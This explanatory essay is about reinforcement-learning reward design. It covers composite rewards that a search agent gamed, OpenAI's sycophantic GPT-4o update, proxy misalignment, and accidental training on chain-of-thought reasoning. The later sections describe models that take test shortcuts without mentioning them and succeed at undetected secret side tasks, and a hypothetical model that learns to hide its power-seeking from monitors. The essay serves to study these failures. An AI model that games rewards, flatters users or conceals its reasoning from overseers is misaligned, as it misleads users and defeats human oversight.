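Published work documents the parts of this example, though not the whole sequence. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) reports that training Qwen3-8B as a chat assistant with standard GRPO improved its answers but doubled their average length, from 1,171 to 2,343 tokens. One established response is a length penalty, which *Debiasing Online Preference Learning via Preference Feature Preservation* (2025) describes as a heuristic.

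Researchers can also remove the bias from the reward model itself. *One Bias After Another* (2026) describes using a probe, a small model that detects a property such as length in the reward model's internal activity, and cancelling what it detects. On school mathematics problems, this closed the gaps due to length without lowering the reward model's baseline accuracy. A team could reasonably release this improvement, but if another team were still subtracting a length penalty, the combined corrections would start to punish long answers. The paper also cites a 2025 finding by Bu and colleagues that existing methods for removing length bias often "overcorrect" and perform poorly afterwards.

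Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, tested how a length penalty affects the rest of a model's behaviour. They trained a three-billion-parameter Llama model on a public reward model's score minus λ points per 100 tokens, with four runs each at λ = 0, 4 and 8. The penalty shortened answers as intended, but it also made the trained model overconfident and less accurate on open-ended factual questions. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions did not change. With λ at zero, confidence and accuracy stayed where they had been before training, so the penalty caused both changes.

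They call this bias substitution, because the pressure of training moves from one unwanted feature to another that is correlated with it. They call it overcorrection when the answers get worse but no new bias appears. They prove that scores on a fixed set of answers cannot distinguish either failure from success, even if the evaluator knows the true quality of every answer. The failures appear only in the answers the policy gives after training on the changed reward. They reviewed 30 published works on reducing such biases and found that none reported enough evidence to rule out these failures.

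A team that noticed the overconfidence might well add a penalty for it too. The new penalty would depend on the length penalty, which depends on the bias in the reward model.

### A search agent with five rewards

Verma's book *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training: What Broke & Why* (2026) records in unusual detail how a reward grew through successive corrections. Verma trained a four-billion-parameter model to answer questions by searching Wikipedia and compared it with Search-R1, a published three-billion-parameter agent.

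The first reward scored only whether the final answer was correct. Performance rose, levelled off around step 2,000 and stayed below that of Search-R1. Verma concluded that this reward gave the policy no guidance on when to search or how to use the results, so it often answered from memory. Verma replaced exact matching with F1, which gives partial credit for overlap with the reference answer, and made several changes to the training algorithm. Training became more stable, but the policy still answered from memory.

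Part of the shortfall came from the turn limit rather than the rewards, because the agent was running out of turns on questions that require several searches. Raising the limit to four improved accuracy on those questions by about 15 percentage points. In a separate run, describing the search tool more accurately also improved results on held-out questions considerably, although the training score barely changed.

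Verma then added four components to F1, each aimed at a particular fault:

| Component | Effect on reward | What it measures | Fault it targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| F1 | Adds | Overlap with the reference answer | Wrong answers |
| Grounding | Adds | Support for the answer in the retrieved passages | Answering from memory |
| Cost | Subtracts | Number of searches and turns | Too many searches |
| Redundancy | Subtracts | Similarity between queries | Repeated searches |
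| Action validity | Subtracts | Malformed tool calls | Broken syntax |

The total reward was a weighted sum, with a weight of 1.0 on F1. At step 500, the agent answered about 26.8% of held-out questions exactly right, averaged across benchmarks. By step 1,000, the training score had risen to about 0.50 and grounding was about 88%, but accuracy had fallen to 19.9%. The agent was making only about one search per question, which kept the cost and redundancy penalties low, and it could earn the grounding reward with a wrong answer as long as the passages seemed to support it.

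Training collapsed at step 1,302, with answers running into the length limit. Verma suspected the limit and doubled it, but the run collapsed again at step 1,416, which is good evidence that the limit wasn't the underlying problem.

Each of the four additions was a sensible correction by itself. Verma, who was responsible for the whole reward, concluded that the mistake was adding them together, because the sum rewarded grounding and economy whether or not the answer was right. Verma argues that changing the weights would only have moved the problem elsewhere.

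Theoretical work on GRPO partly supports this. *GDEPO* (2026) shows that the other components in a composite reward can give a correct answer a negative advantage, so training makes that answer less likely. *Multi-Reward Hacking* (2026) argues that lowering the weight on an auxiliary reward is not reliably safe. If all eight answers in a group are wrong but two earn the auxiliary reward, those two each have an advantage of √(6/2) ≈ 1.73 after GRPO divides by the standard deviation, whether the auxiliary weight is 1 or 0.01. This argument may not apply to Verma's run, because Verma had earlier removed that division.

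### Making the corrections depend on correctness

Verma's solution was to multiply the four corrections by a gate that opens as the answer improves:

R = F1 + F1 · σ(F1) · (w_g · grounding − w_c · cost − w_r · redundancy − w_a · invalid actions)

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). The gate, F1 · σ(F1), is 0 for a completely wrong answer, 0.31 for an F1 of 0.5 and 0.73 for a perfect answer. A wrong answer therefore earns nothing for being well grounded. Verma reports that this stopped the reward hacking. A simple on-off switch would have had the same effect on wrong answers, but the smooth gate also gives partly correct answers some credit for good searching.

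One drawback of the formula is that it also cancels the penalties when an answer is completely wrong, so an agent that makes twenty useless searches and then answers wrongly loses nothing for the searches. Later in the book, Verma advises designers of web agents to always apply penalties for malformed calls, unsafe actions and repeated loops, and to gate only the rewards for efficiency and style. Another drawback is that a policy that is almost never right learns almost nothing from the four components, because the gate removes them when the answer is completely wrong.

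The gate also makes every correction depend on how the team measures correctness. If someone tightened the answer matching so that a typical F1 fell from 0.5 to 0.3, the gate would fall from 0.31 to 0.17, and all four corrections would lose about 45% of their influence without anyone editing them. This dependence is visible in the code, unlike a length penalty's dependence on a reward model's bias.

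Other researchers have had good results from conditional rewards. *Dissecting Long-Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Models* (2025) describes a length reward that compares correct answers only with other correct answers. This reward greatly shortened a 1.5-billion-parameter model's output with almost no loss of accuracy. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* recommends multiplying the reward by a length factor instead of subtracting a penalty. This raised Qwen3-8B's score on a chat benchmark from 77.2 to 92.8, while its average answer grew only from 1,171 to 1,178 tokens.

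### How far Verma's evidence goes

Verma tested the final design by changing or removing parts of it. With F1 as the only reward, the agent searched far too often, training collapsed, and Verma stopped the run at about step 600. The corrections were therefore useful, even though simply adding them together had caused problems. Verma suggests that several different rewards keep training going because they don't all stop providing a signal at the same time.

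Without the gate, the agent got worse but did not collapse as it had earlier, possibly because the final design also included Clip-Cov, which prevents the policy from settling on a narrow range of answers too soon. The worst of the four altered designs held the gate constant. Since a constant gate only rescales the weights in a sum, this result is the most direct evidence for Verma's claim that different weights would not have solved the problem.

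The tests of individual components are incomplete, so it is still unclear whether the agent needed all four corrections. The run that omitted grounding ran out of memory at about step 618. Verma paused the run that omitted the cost penalty at about step 250, and the run that omitted the redundancy penalty had not started when the book came out.

Verma's four attempts to scale each component separately all failed. The first used the five original components. The second used components based on search strategy and became unstable. The third added a gate and ran out of memory at about step 213. The fourth budgeted each component's contribution and had learned nothing by step 250. Verma argues that better searching tends to raise F1, grounding and cost together, so rewards and penalties counteract each other, and that equal scaling makes this worse by giving a minor penalty as much influence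 as correctness. This is plausible, but one version crashed and another ran out of memory, so the four failures are weaker evidence against separate scaling than Verma suggests.

The overall results don't show how much the gate helped. In the main comparison, Verma's agent beat Search-R1 on two of six benchmarks, including TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions (61.1% against 58.7%), but its average was lower (28.2% against 33.9%). Verma attributes the wins to the gated reward. However, the agent's scores on TriviaQA and on a second benchmark, Natural Questions, match those from the run with the improved tool description, so the description may account for much of the improvement.

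Verma reports other limits. The models were small, and many of the early measurements used only about 36 questions per benchmark, so the margin of error was about 16 percentage points. A later version of the agent scored 66.7% on TriviaQA on a test of that size. With 500 questions, it scored 55.6% in one evaluation and 44.0% in another, and Verma has not resolved the discrepancy. Verma calculates that establishing a difference of five percentage points would take about 16 runs of each design, but the book lists only one run for each altered design.

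### Drift that no component scored

Teams can only correct faults they have noticed. In *Outside the Purview of the Reward*, Raj, Malik and colleagues (2026) examined what happened to behaviour that no reward component covered. At the company Gnani.AI, they trained two versions of a 30-billion-parameter model for English and eight Indian languages, starting from the same supervised checkpoint but using different rewards.

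The first version earned rewards for mathematics, structured data, workplace tool use and multiple-choice questions, and none of these rewards depended on the language of the answer. Its score on MATH, a set of competition-style problems, rose from 48.7% to 84.8%. But on questions about a supplied passage in an Indian language, its F1 score fell from 36.5 to 17.2, and the share of its answers in English rose from 8.7% to 91.7%. On the English version of the test, its F1 score rose by 11.7 points.

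The graders gave the policy no incentive to keep answering in Indian languages, since they accepted machine-readable data and English function names. They may even have rewarded English more. When the same prompt produced answers in both Indian and Latin scripts, those in Latin script earned 0.168 more reward on average. This is only a correlation, and the gap shrinks to 0.066 when very short answers are included.

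Most of the measured gain in mathematics also came from presenting answers in the expected format. The share of answers in the box that the grader looked for rose from 55.2% to 91.6%, which accounts for about 95% of the improvement. Accuracy among boxed answers rose only from 91.1% to 92.6%. The model may still have solved more problems than before.

For the second version, Raj and colleagues added tasks that involved following instructions in Indian languages, with the reward

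R = R_task + 0.3 · R_lang − 0.3 · R_rep

R_task is the fraction of the instructions that the answer satisfies. R_lang, the language reward, is the fraction of the answer's words that are in the requested script, and R_rep penalises repetition. R_lang does not cover the model's written reasoning, so the model can still reason in English.

In an earlier attempt to reward Indian languages, all the training data and rewards were for those languages, and the model began to answer English prompts in Indian scripts too. The final training prompts included a pool of English examples, 9.9% of the total, to prevent this. The pool exists only to offset this side effect, so anyone who weakens the language reward will also need to reconsider the pool.

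The second version did much better than the first on the tests that had suffered. It gave exactly the right answer to 32.0% of the questions about Indian-language passages, compared with 12.9% for the first version, and did slightly better on MATH. But several abilities that the added rewards did not cover were worse:

- **Tool use:** the model usually made one tool call at a time, even when a task required several at once. Accuracy on tasks with parallel calls fell almost to zero. Given another turn, it supplied the missing call in 95 of 96 cases, so it had picked up the turn-by-turn habit of its training tasks without losing the underlying ability.
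- **Code:** its score on LiveCodeBench, a programming test, was 48.2%, against 61.3% for the first version. The supervised checkpoint had scored 51.4%, so most of this gap was an improvement that the second version missed out on.
- **Competition mathematics:** its score on the 2025 AIME was 65.4%, compared with 74.4% for the first version and 72.9% for the supervised checkpoint. Both versions trained on mathematics, but neither set of rewards targeted problems of this difficulty.

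Even the behaviour that R_lang did score got worse on one test of translated instructions, where the share of output in the requested script fell from 95.1% to 84.6%. Including a reward component for a behaviour therefore doesn't guarantee that training will preserve it.

The correction cascade explains only some of these results. A simpler explanation for the first version's drift into English is that no component scored the language of the answer. The cascade fits the English pool better. The experiment also can't show which change caused which result, because the two versions differed in tasks, rewards and group sizes, and the main comparison used a single run of each.

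In a later round, they trained the second version on scores from a judge model that read the whole answer. Within 20 steps, its F1 score on the Indian-language passages fell from 50.4 to 17.7, although the model got better at following instructions about supplied text. They suspect that the judge gave higher scores to fuller answers than to the short quotations the passage test requires, but they did not test this. Training the model for 20 steps to imitate an earlier version of itself, with no reward, brought the F1 score back up to 47.1.

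## Testing changes one at a time and releasing them together

Raj and colleagues could not tell which of their changes caused which result, because they made several at once. A company can avoid this problem by testing each change separately, which also suits how teams divide the work. But users receive a single model that contains all the changes, and the separate tests may predict its behavior poorly. The best-known case is an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. OpenAI released the update in April 2025 and withdrew it within days because it was sycophantic, telling users what they wanted to hear.

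### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2 May 2025) explains how the company assembled such updates. In the year since GPT-4o arrived in ChatGPT, OpenAI had released five major updates focused on personality and helpfulness, each involving new post-training. Often many small adjustments to the training process were "independently tested and then combined" into one model, which the company evaluated for launch. The rewards covered whether answers were correct, helpful and safe, whether users liked them, and whether they followed the Model Spec, OpenAI's published description of how its models should behave. OpenAI was always experimenting with new reward signals and acknowledged that each had its quirks.

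The April update combined several candidate improvements, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One was a new reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. OpenAI considered this signal often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. The reward also created a feedback loop, because users were rating the output of earlier training.

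*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times article based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, gives more detail. Engineers made many versions of GPT-4o with slightly different recipes and kept the handful that scored highest on intelligence and safety. They then ran an A/B test, which gives different versions to different users and compares how the users respond. A version known internally as HH stood out because users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back to it daily.

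OpenAI therefore tested the combined model as well as the separate changes. The checks gave these results:

| Check | What it examined | Result for the April update |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Mathematics, coding, chat, personality and usefulness, on fixed sets of prompts | Generally good |
| Safety evaluations | Mostly harm by malicious users, plus topics such as suicide and health | Among the highest-scoring candidates, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries |
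| A/B test | Ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage among a small number of users | Users seemed to like it |
| Expert testing | How the model came across to experienced staff | Some testers felt that the behaviour was slightly off |

None of the launch evaluations tracked sycophancy. Some OpenAI researchers were studying related problems, such as emotional reliance on the model, but their work was not yet part of the launch process. By OpenAI's account, its expert testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy either, as some were more concerned about a change in the model's tone and style. But Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that members of Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, found HH too eager to prolong conversations and to validate users in over-the-top language, and set up a Slack channel to discuss its sycophancy.

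The update had done well in evaluations and an A/B test, and only the testers' judgment counted against it. OpenAI chose to launch it, and later described this as the wrong call. The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday it was clear that something was wrong. Besides flattering people, the model was validating their doubts, fuelling anger and urging impulsive actions. That night OpenAI changed the system prompt, the instructions that the model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

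### Conflicting accounts of the cause

OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed a single mistake, focusing too much on short-term feedback. Joanne Jang, the head of Model Behavior, gave a similar answer in an online question-and-answer session, as reported in VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025). Jang also described an earlier unwanted side effect, in which early efforts to reduce hallucinations, or invented facts, had led to models that hedged compulsively.

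In its report of 2 May, OpenAI gave an "early assessment" that each change had looked beneficial individually but "may have played a part" in the sycophancy when combined. It believed that the changes together had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. It also believed that user ratings had probably amplified the shift, because they can favour agreeable answers. Memory sometimes made sycophancy worse, but OpenAI had no evidence that it did so generally.

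According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, however, teams that examined the ingredients of HH found one cause, the excessive weight they had given to exchanges that users liked. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) gives another possible cause, quoting Aidan McLaughlin, an OpenAI model designer, who wrote that the update launched with a system message that had unintended effects.

Researchers usually settle such a question with an ablation, in which they remove one ingredient, repeat the training and compare the results. OpenAI published no ablation for this update. Georgetown Law noted in July 2025 that the company had released only high-level summaries and had not arranged for independent verification. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* introduced a standing process for investigating and disclosing such problems, but the six reports released with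 it cover the preceding six months and so do not include this update. The claim that the changes caused the problem in combination is therefore the judgment of people who could inspect the training, without published figures for the effect of any of the changes.

### How three changes can pass and their combination fail

Simple arithmetic shows that OpenAI's account is at least possible. Suppose an unwanted behaviour, such as praising a bad plan, occurs in 1.8% of answers (log-odds of −4), and three teams each propose a change that adds 1.5 to the log-odds. The formula from the discussion of entanglement converts the results back to frequencies.

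| Changes in the model | Log-odds | Frequency |
|---|---|---|
| None | −4.0 | 1.8% |
| Any one | −2.5 | 7.6% |
| Any two | −1.0 | 27% |
| All three | +0.5 | 62% |

If the company rejects any change that makes the model praise bad plans more than 10% of the time, all three changes pass when tested separately. But a model with all three changes praises bad plans more than half the time.

Part of this failure arises because the rule lets every team use most of the same allowance. Each change raises the frequency by 5.8 percentage points, so the three together would take it to 19% even if the increases simply added up. The curved relationship between log-odds and frequency accounts for the rest of the rise, from 19% to 62%.

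Dividing the allowance equally in percentage points would limit each change to about 4.5%, but three changes at that limit would together produce the behaviour 24% of the time. Dividing it equally in log-odds avoids this and gives a limit of 3.2% per change. To enforce that limit, a team needs about 1,900 answers from each version, which gives an 80% chance of distinguishing 3.2% from 1.8% at the 5% significance level. Distinguishing 7.6% from 1.8% takes only about 200. The team must also know in advance how many other changes will go into the release.

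The example also suggests how a team could blame one change when several were responsible. Adding one change to the original model raises the frequency by about 6 points, but removing one from the finished model lowers it by 35 points, from 62% to 27%. If one of the three changes were a reward for thumbs-up ratings, a team that removed it would see more than half of the problem disappear and might well stop looking. Removing either of the other changes would have had the same effect. The three drops add up to 106 points, although the total rise was only 60. It could therefore be true both that OpenAI overweighted user ratings and that several changes combined to cause the problem. To apportion the blame, a team would have to test adding each change by itself to the original model as well as removing it from the finished one.

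Changes can also combine across releases. After withdrawing HH, OpenAI went back to GG, a version from late March. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that GG was sycophantic too, and that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that "the last couple of" updates had this fault. The changes introduced in HH therefore can't account for all of the sycophancy, and they may have had a larger effect because the model was already sycophantic. In the example, if an earlier release had raised the rate of the behaviour to 12%, one more change of the same strength would raise it to 38%, an increase of 26 points instead of 6. A team that compares each change only with the current model won't notice how much of the allowance earlier releases have used up.

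### Weakening the primary reward

OpenAI claims more specifically that the changes weakened a reward which had been restraining sycophancy. Even testing the changes in pairs might miss such an effect. Suppose the primary reward scores a frank answer 1.0 higher than a flattering one, and each of three new components scores the flattering answer 0.4 higher. The frank answer leads by 0.6 with one new component and by 0.2 with two, but with all three the flattering answer leads by 0.2.

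How abruptly the policy switches depends on the drift penalty. If β = 0.05 and the reference model gives both answers the same probability, the ideal policy produces the flattering answer less than once in 100,000 times with one new component, 1.8% of the time with two, and 98% of the time with three.

In the earlier example, a team that had measured each change alone and each pair could have added up the effects and predicted about 60% for all three together, close to the true 62%. Here the same method predicts about 5%. The log-odds still add up exactly, but a team can't estimate them by sampling if the flattering answer never appears in its samples. It could write a flattering answer and check the probability the model assigns to it, but it would think to do this only if someone already suspected flattery.

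New rewards could weaken an old one in several ways. OpenAI might have lowered the primary reward's weight to make room for the others. The training algorithm might have rescaled the total, as GRPO does, so that the primary reward counted for less at the same weight. Or the primary reward might have kept its full strength and been outscored by the others, as in the example. OpenAI did not say which happened, or what the primary reward measured. The difference matters to the people who maintain that reward, because only the first would appear as an edit to its settings. It is also unclear how memory or fresher data would weaken a reward, since neither is a reward component.

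### The cost of testing combinations

Changes can also be tested together, but the number of combinations grows quickly. Ten changes form 10 × 9/2 = 45 pairs and 2¹⁰ = 1,024 subsets, including the one with no changes. Testing each subset requires training a model with those changes.

Interaction effects also take more data to measure than the effects of single changes. The statistician Andrew Gelman (2023), in *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction*, gives a short derivation, which carries over to training runs. Suppose a team has N runs whose results vary with standard deviation σ. To measure one change, it includes the change in half the runs and compares the two averages. Each average of N/2 results has a variance of 2σ²/N, so the difference between them has a standard error of

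√(2σ²/N + 2σ²/N) = 2σ/√N

To measure an interaction between changes A and B, the team divides the runs into four groups of N/4, which receive neither change, only A, only B, or both. The interaction is the effect of A when B is present minus its effect when B is absent:

(both − only B) − (only A − neither)

This involves four averages, each with a variance of 4σ²/N, so the standard error is

√(4 × 4σ²/N) = 4σ/√N

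The standard error for an interaction is twice as large as for a single effect. Because standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of runs, the team needs four times as many runs to measure an interaction as precisely as a single effect of the same size. If the interaction is half as large as the single effect, the standard error has to be halved again, which takes sixteen times as many runs as the single effect needs.

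Verma estimates that establishing a single effect of five percentage points in a small search agent takes about 16 runs per design, or 32 in total. An interaction of five points would take four times as many, or 128, and one of 2.5 points would take 512. The same runs can provide evidence about all 45 pairs of the ten changes if each run includes about half of the changes. Even so, few teams could complete 128 full training runs of a large model before each update.

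Using fewer runs to test for interactions gives misleading results. Gelman calculates that a study with an 80% chance of detecting a single effect has a 10% chance of detecting an interaction half that size. When such a study finds a statistically significant interaction, the estimate is on average more than three times the true size.

Gelman assumes the ratio of one half, and the interactions that matter most here may well be larger. For any two changes in the 62% example, the average effect of a change is 12.6 percentage points and the interaction is 13.5, so the factor is about four. A factor of sixteen is too high for a behaviour that starts out rare and becomes common.

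The factors and the 1,024 subsets also matter only for working out which changes are responsible. To find out whether the finished model misbehaves, a team needs to test only that model, provided the test measures the right behaviour. OpenAI had the finished model and spent time evaluating it, so the missing sycophancy test may explain the release better than the separate testing of changes does.

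OpenAI filled that gap by scoring answers for sycophancy on conversations resembling real ones and using the score as a reward in training (*GPT-5 System Card*, 2025). On an offline test where lower is better, the most recent GPT-4o scored 0.145 and the standard GPT-5 model scored 0.052. In early tests on live traffic, sycophancy was 69% less common for free users and 75% less common for paying users. GPT-5 differed from GPT-4o in many other ways, so these figures don't isolate the effect of the reward. The reward is also one more correction that later changes could disturb.

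### Cheaper ways to look for interactions

Testing on very small models makes it practical to try more combinations. *Olmo 3* (2025), which describes an open language model, did this for pretraining data. It trained many models of 30 million parameters on different mixtures of sources, then fitted a statistical model for each task to predict how any other mixture would perform. When new data arrived late, it kept the earlier results fixed and tuned only the additions. This avoided starting again, but it assumes that the new data would not have changed the best proportions of the old data.

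The approach is harder to apply to rewards. A model with 30 million parameters can show whether more code in the training data helps it predict code, but it can barely hold a conversation, so it probably can't show whether three rewards will together produce skilful flattery.

Ablations are much easier to run when the ingredients are instructions in a prompt, because nobody has to retrain anything. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, from April 2026, describes such a case in the company's coding assistant. The new model, Claude Opus 4.7, tended to be wordy, so Anthropic added a line to the system prompt that limited final responses to 100 words, unless the task needed more, and text between tool calls to 25. Several weeks of internal testing showed no loss of quality, and Anthropic released the line with the model on 16 April.

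Complaints about quality had been growing since early March, partly because of two earlier, unrelated changes. The three changes affected different users at different times, and together they looked like a general decline. While investigating, Anthropic removed lines from the system prompt to see what each one did and used a broader set of evaluations than before. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.7 and its predecessor, and the company withdrew the line on 20 April.

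Anthropic concluded that the line had hurt coding "in combination with other prompt changes". Removing the line from the full prompt shows that it did harm alongside the other lines, but not whether it would have done harm without them. The broader evaluations may have mattered more than the ablations, because the original tests had not detected the problem even with the line in place. Still, Anthropic named the line responsible and published a figure for its effect, which OpenAI did not do for any of the changes in its update.

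Both companies relied on user complaints to discover that something was wrong. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes a way for OpenAI to find problems that no test anticipated. Language model judges search real conversations for signs that the user's mood is getting worse, then assess whether the assistant was at fault. Conversations with such a decline were about twice as likely to contain violations of the Model Spec. In one, the assistant ended almost every message by asking whether to go on. Asking once is harmless, but the assistant asked eight times in a row and annoyed the user.

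This method can catch effects that emerge only from a combination of changes, though only after release. It seems poorly suited to catching sycophancy, because flattery tends to improve the user's mood. The judges would have found no decline in many of the people GPT-4o flattered.

### Harmless examples that mislead in aggregate

The same difficulty arises with individual training examples. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (April 2026), a report on the model Claude Mythos Preview, lists ways in which training could accidentally produce a misaligned model, one that acts against its developers' intentions. One is "proxy misalignment", in which a model generalises wrongly from data that is biased or unbalanced in aggregate, although each item may look harmless by itself.

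Anthropic's first example is the difficulty of getting refusals right. A model learns when to refuse from examples of refusing dangerous requests and complying with harmless ones. It generalises correctly only if both sets are diverse and properly balanced. Suppose a question about household chemicals uses a phrase that is four times as common in harmless requests as in dangerous ones. A model trained on equal numbers of both would estimate the odds of danger at 1 to 4, a probability of 20%. With nine dangerous requests for every harmless one in the training data, the odds would be 9 to 4, a probability of 69%, and the model would tend to refuse. A reviewer who read the examples one by one would find every refusal and answer appropriate.

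This is a form of entanglement, because the effect of adding a hundred refusals depends on how many compliant answers the model also sees. If one team wrote the refusals and another wrote the compliant answers, neither would control the ratio. In another, more speculative example from Anthropic, training that rewards long-term planning could in theory lead a model to seek power, even if it had only earned rewards for benign outcomes.

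Anthropic classes proxy misalignment as a kind that developers cannot detect in the post-training data. Before training, the company checks its training environments for exploitable rewards and for prompts that don't match their rewards, and during training it monitors what the model does. The checks before training caught many problems but missed others. Neither these checks nor the monitoring is designed to catch a fault in the balance of the whole collection of environments.

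Anthropic expects faults that arise from accidental generalisation to be less severe than faults that training directly rewards, because it sees no reason for the accidental ones to be coherent, strategic or covert. This judgment concerns catastrophic risk from a model acting on its own. Incoherent faults can still harm people, and OpenAI linked GPT-4o's sycophancy to concerns about mental health and emotional over-reliance.

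The GPT-4o update resembles proxy misalignment in that each change looked beneficial by itself. But Anthropic counts sycophancy as direct misalignment when training reinforces it, and a reward based on users' ratings could easily have done that. If the combined rewards did favour flattery, flattering answers would have earned some of the highest totals in the rollouts of the final training run. Someone who read the top-scoring answers from that run would have had a good chance of noticing the problem, which people reviewing each change separately could have missed.

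## Undeclared consumers: outputs used where their producers did not expect

A reward component may score parts of a rollout that nobody meant it to score, and its scores may feed systems its owner doesn't know about. Reading the top-scoring answers from a training run can show what the rewards favour together, but it doesn't reveal either problem. Both resemble the undeclared consumers that Sculley and colleagues describe.

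"Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems" describes how a model's predictions end up somewhere widely accessible, such as a log file, and another team builds on them without telling the model's owners. When the owners change the model, they also change the other team's system, possibly for the worse. Once the owners discover this, they may find even improvements slow and difficult to make, because they have to work out who depends on the old behaviour.

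Sculley and colleagues equate undeclared consumers with visibility debt in ordinary software, where code that a whole company can see gains users its owner never planned for. Build files record which code depends on which, and *Searching for Build Debt*, by Morgenthaler, Gridnev and colleagues, describes how Google engineers tried to clean them up. A column of scores in a log has no such file, so its owner has to ask other people whether they use it.

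"Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems" (2015) argues that without barriers, engineers will "naturally use the most convenient signal at hand", especially close to a deadline. It suggests access restrictions and strict service-level agreements, which set out what a producer promises its known users. A reward stack offers many convenient signals. A reward model, for example, can score almost any answer in moments, and it took a lot of work to build, so other teams have good reason to reuse it.

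### Reward code that could read the reasoning

Many language models now write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought (CoT), before they answer or act. Researchers read it for signs of misbehaviour. A model that loses reward for what it writes there may stop writing it, so companies usually try to keep the reasoning away from the reward components.

In an invented example of the incentive, a coding task gives 1 point for passing the tests. An honest attempt passes 60% of the time, while a shortcut, such as copying the expected outputs into the program, always passes. The team then adds a 1-point penalty for shortcuts, which it can detect from either the program or the model's reasoning.

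| Rollout | Average reward from tests alone | With a penalty based on the program | With a penalty based on the reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest attempt | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Shortcut, mentioned in the reasoning | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Shortcut, not mentioned | 1.0 | 0.0 | 1.0 |

The model earns the most reward by being honest when the penalty is based on the program, but by taking a shortcut without mentioning it when the penalty is based on the reasoning. Penalizing the reasoning also removes the evidence that researchers would have used to find the shortcut.

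In April 2026, Anthropic disclosed that a technical error had given reward code access to the written reasoning in about 8% of Claude Mythos Preview's reinforcement learning episodes. In some cases, that code included reward models. The error was confined to tasks that involved using a computer through its graphical interface, office tasks, and a small set of STEM problems. It also affected two earlier models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

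Anthropic does not know how much the error changed the finished model's reasoning, but thinks it plausible that the error affected the model's ability to reason opaquely or keep secrets. In SHADE-Arena, a test where a model tries to complete a secret side task without being detected, the success rate among transcripts with long reasoning rose from about 0% for previous models to about 3.8% for Mythos Preview. But Mythos Preview was also far more capable than its predecessors, so the rise is weak evidence that the error had an effect.

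A more reassuring test replaced the model's reasoning on mathematics problems with a paraphrase. The model did just as well, which suggests that its original wording contained no hidden information that helped it solve the problems. But the test can't detect what the model leaves out of its reasoning, and a penalty on the reasoning would encourage such omissions.

*Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, by the AI safety group Redwood Research, describes an earlier error that exposed the reasoning in less than 0.01% of Opus 4.6's samples to the reward signal, mostly near the end of training. Claude Opus 4's reasoning had also been exposed, apparently because Anthropic had not decided whether it wanted to prevent this. Redwood treats the Opus 4 case as a miscommunication. The case fits the 2015 account poorly, since a consumer can be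 undeclared only if somebody has decided who may use the output.

The 8% error fits better, because Anthropic had a policy and the reward code violated it across three models without anyone noticing. It is less certain that convenience explains the error. Passing a whole transcript to the reward code may well have been the easiest way to build a task, but Anthropic's account mentions only a technical error. Redwood Research suggests that many groups were building tasks in parallel, but describes this as speculation.

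### A reward that changed the reasoning

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) estimates the effect of one such connection, training on written reasoning from a small existing run that was not part of any production model. Cheng (2026) quotes the main figures in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*.

During training, terms related to shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while solution features that tend to accompany shortcuts became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Anyone who judged the run by the shortcut-related terms would have concluded that the model was taking fewer shortcuts.

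These percentages measure different things, but combining them gives a rough idea of the scale. Suppose the number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, from 100 to 126. The number the model didn't mention would then have risen about fourfold, from 11 to 46, while the number it mentioned would have fallen by about 10%, from 89 to 80. Related terms fell much more, by 61%. If these assumptions are about right, the model still mentioned most of its shortcuts but used far fewer of the related terms when it did.

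Google compared this with a similar run in which the reasoning was no longer an input to the reward. In that run, the model mentioned shortcuts about as often at the end as at the beginning. This is good evidence that direct pressure on the reasoning caused the decline in mentions. It is weaker evidence about what caused the rise in shortcuts, since a model may discover more of them during training anyway.

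### When exposure has little effect

OpenAI made a mistake similar to Anthropic's and found little sign of damage. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* assesses the company's investigation. Graders that contributed to the reward had access to the reasoning of several recent models. For one of these models, GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader scored 1.5% of the rollouts. OpenAI discovered the problem by scanning past training runs with a system it had built to detect such exposure.

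OpenAI first checked whether seeing the reasoning changed the grader's scores. A grader that could see the reasoning agreed with one that could not about as often as two graders that could not see it, and had slightly different instructions, agreed with each other. OpenAI also measured how well the reasoning reveals what a model is doing, and this measure stayed fairly constant over the affected part of training. It repeated the training for a related model, GPT-5.4 Instant, and again found no effect on this measure.

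Redwood Research mostly agreed with OpenAI's conclusion that a large effect was unlikely, but pointed out that these methods could miss a small one. Two graders with slightly different instructions might disagree 3% of the time, which would hide a 1% effect caused by seeing the reasoning. Redwood also describes a hypothetical model that mentions seeking power in 0.1% of the affected rollouts and gets lower scores only in those rollouts. With 1.5% of all rollouts affected, that would be 15 in every million. In a very large training run, this might still be enough to teach the model to stop mentioning power-seeking, while the general measure would barely change.

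OpenAI had also run experiments that deliberately put pressure on the reasoning. All but one applied this pressure to more samples than any released model had received, without changing the properties OpenAI tested. Redwood Research found this convincing for those properties, but noted that rare admissions of misaligned goals might respond differently.

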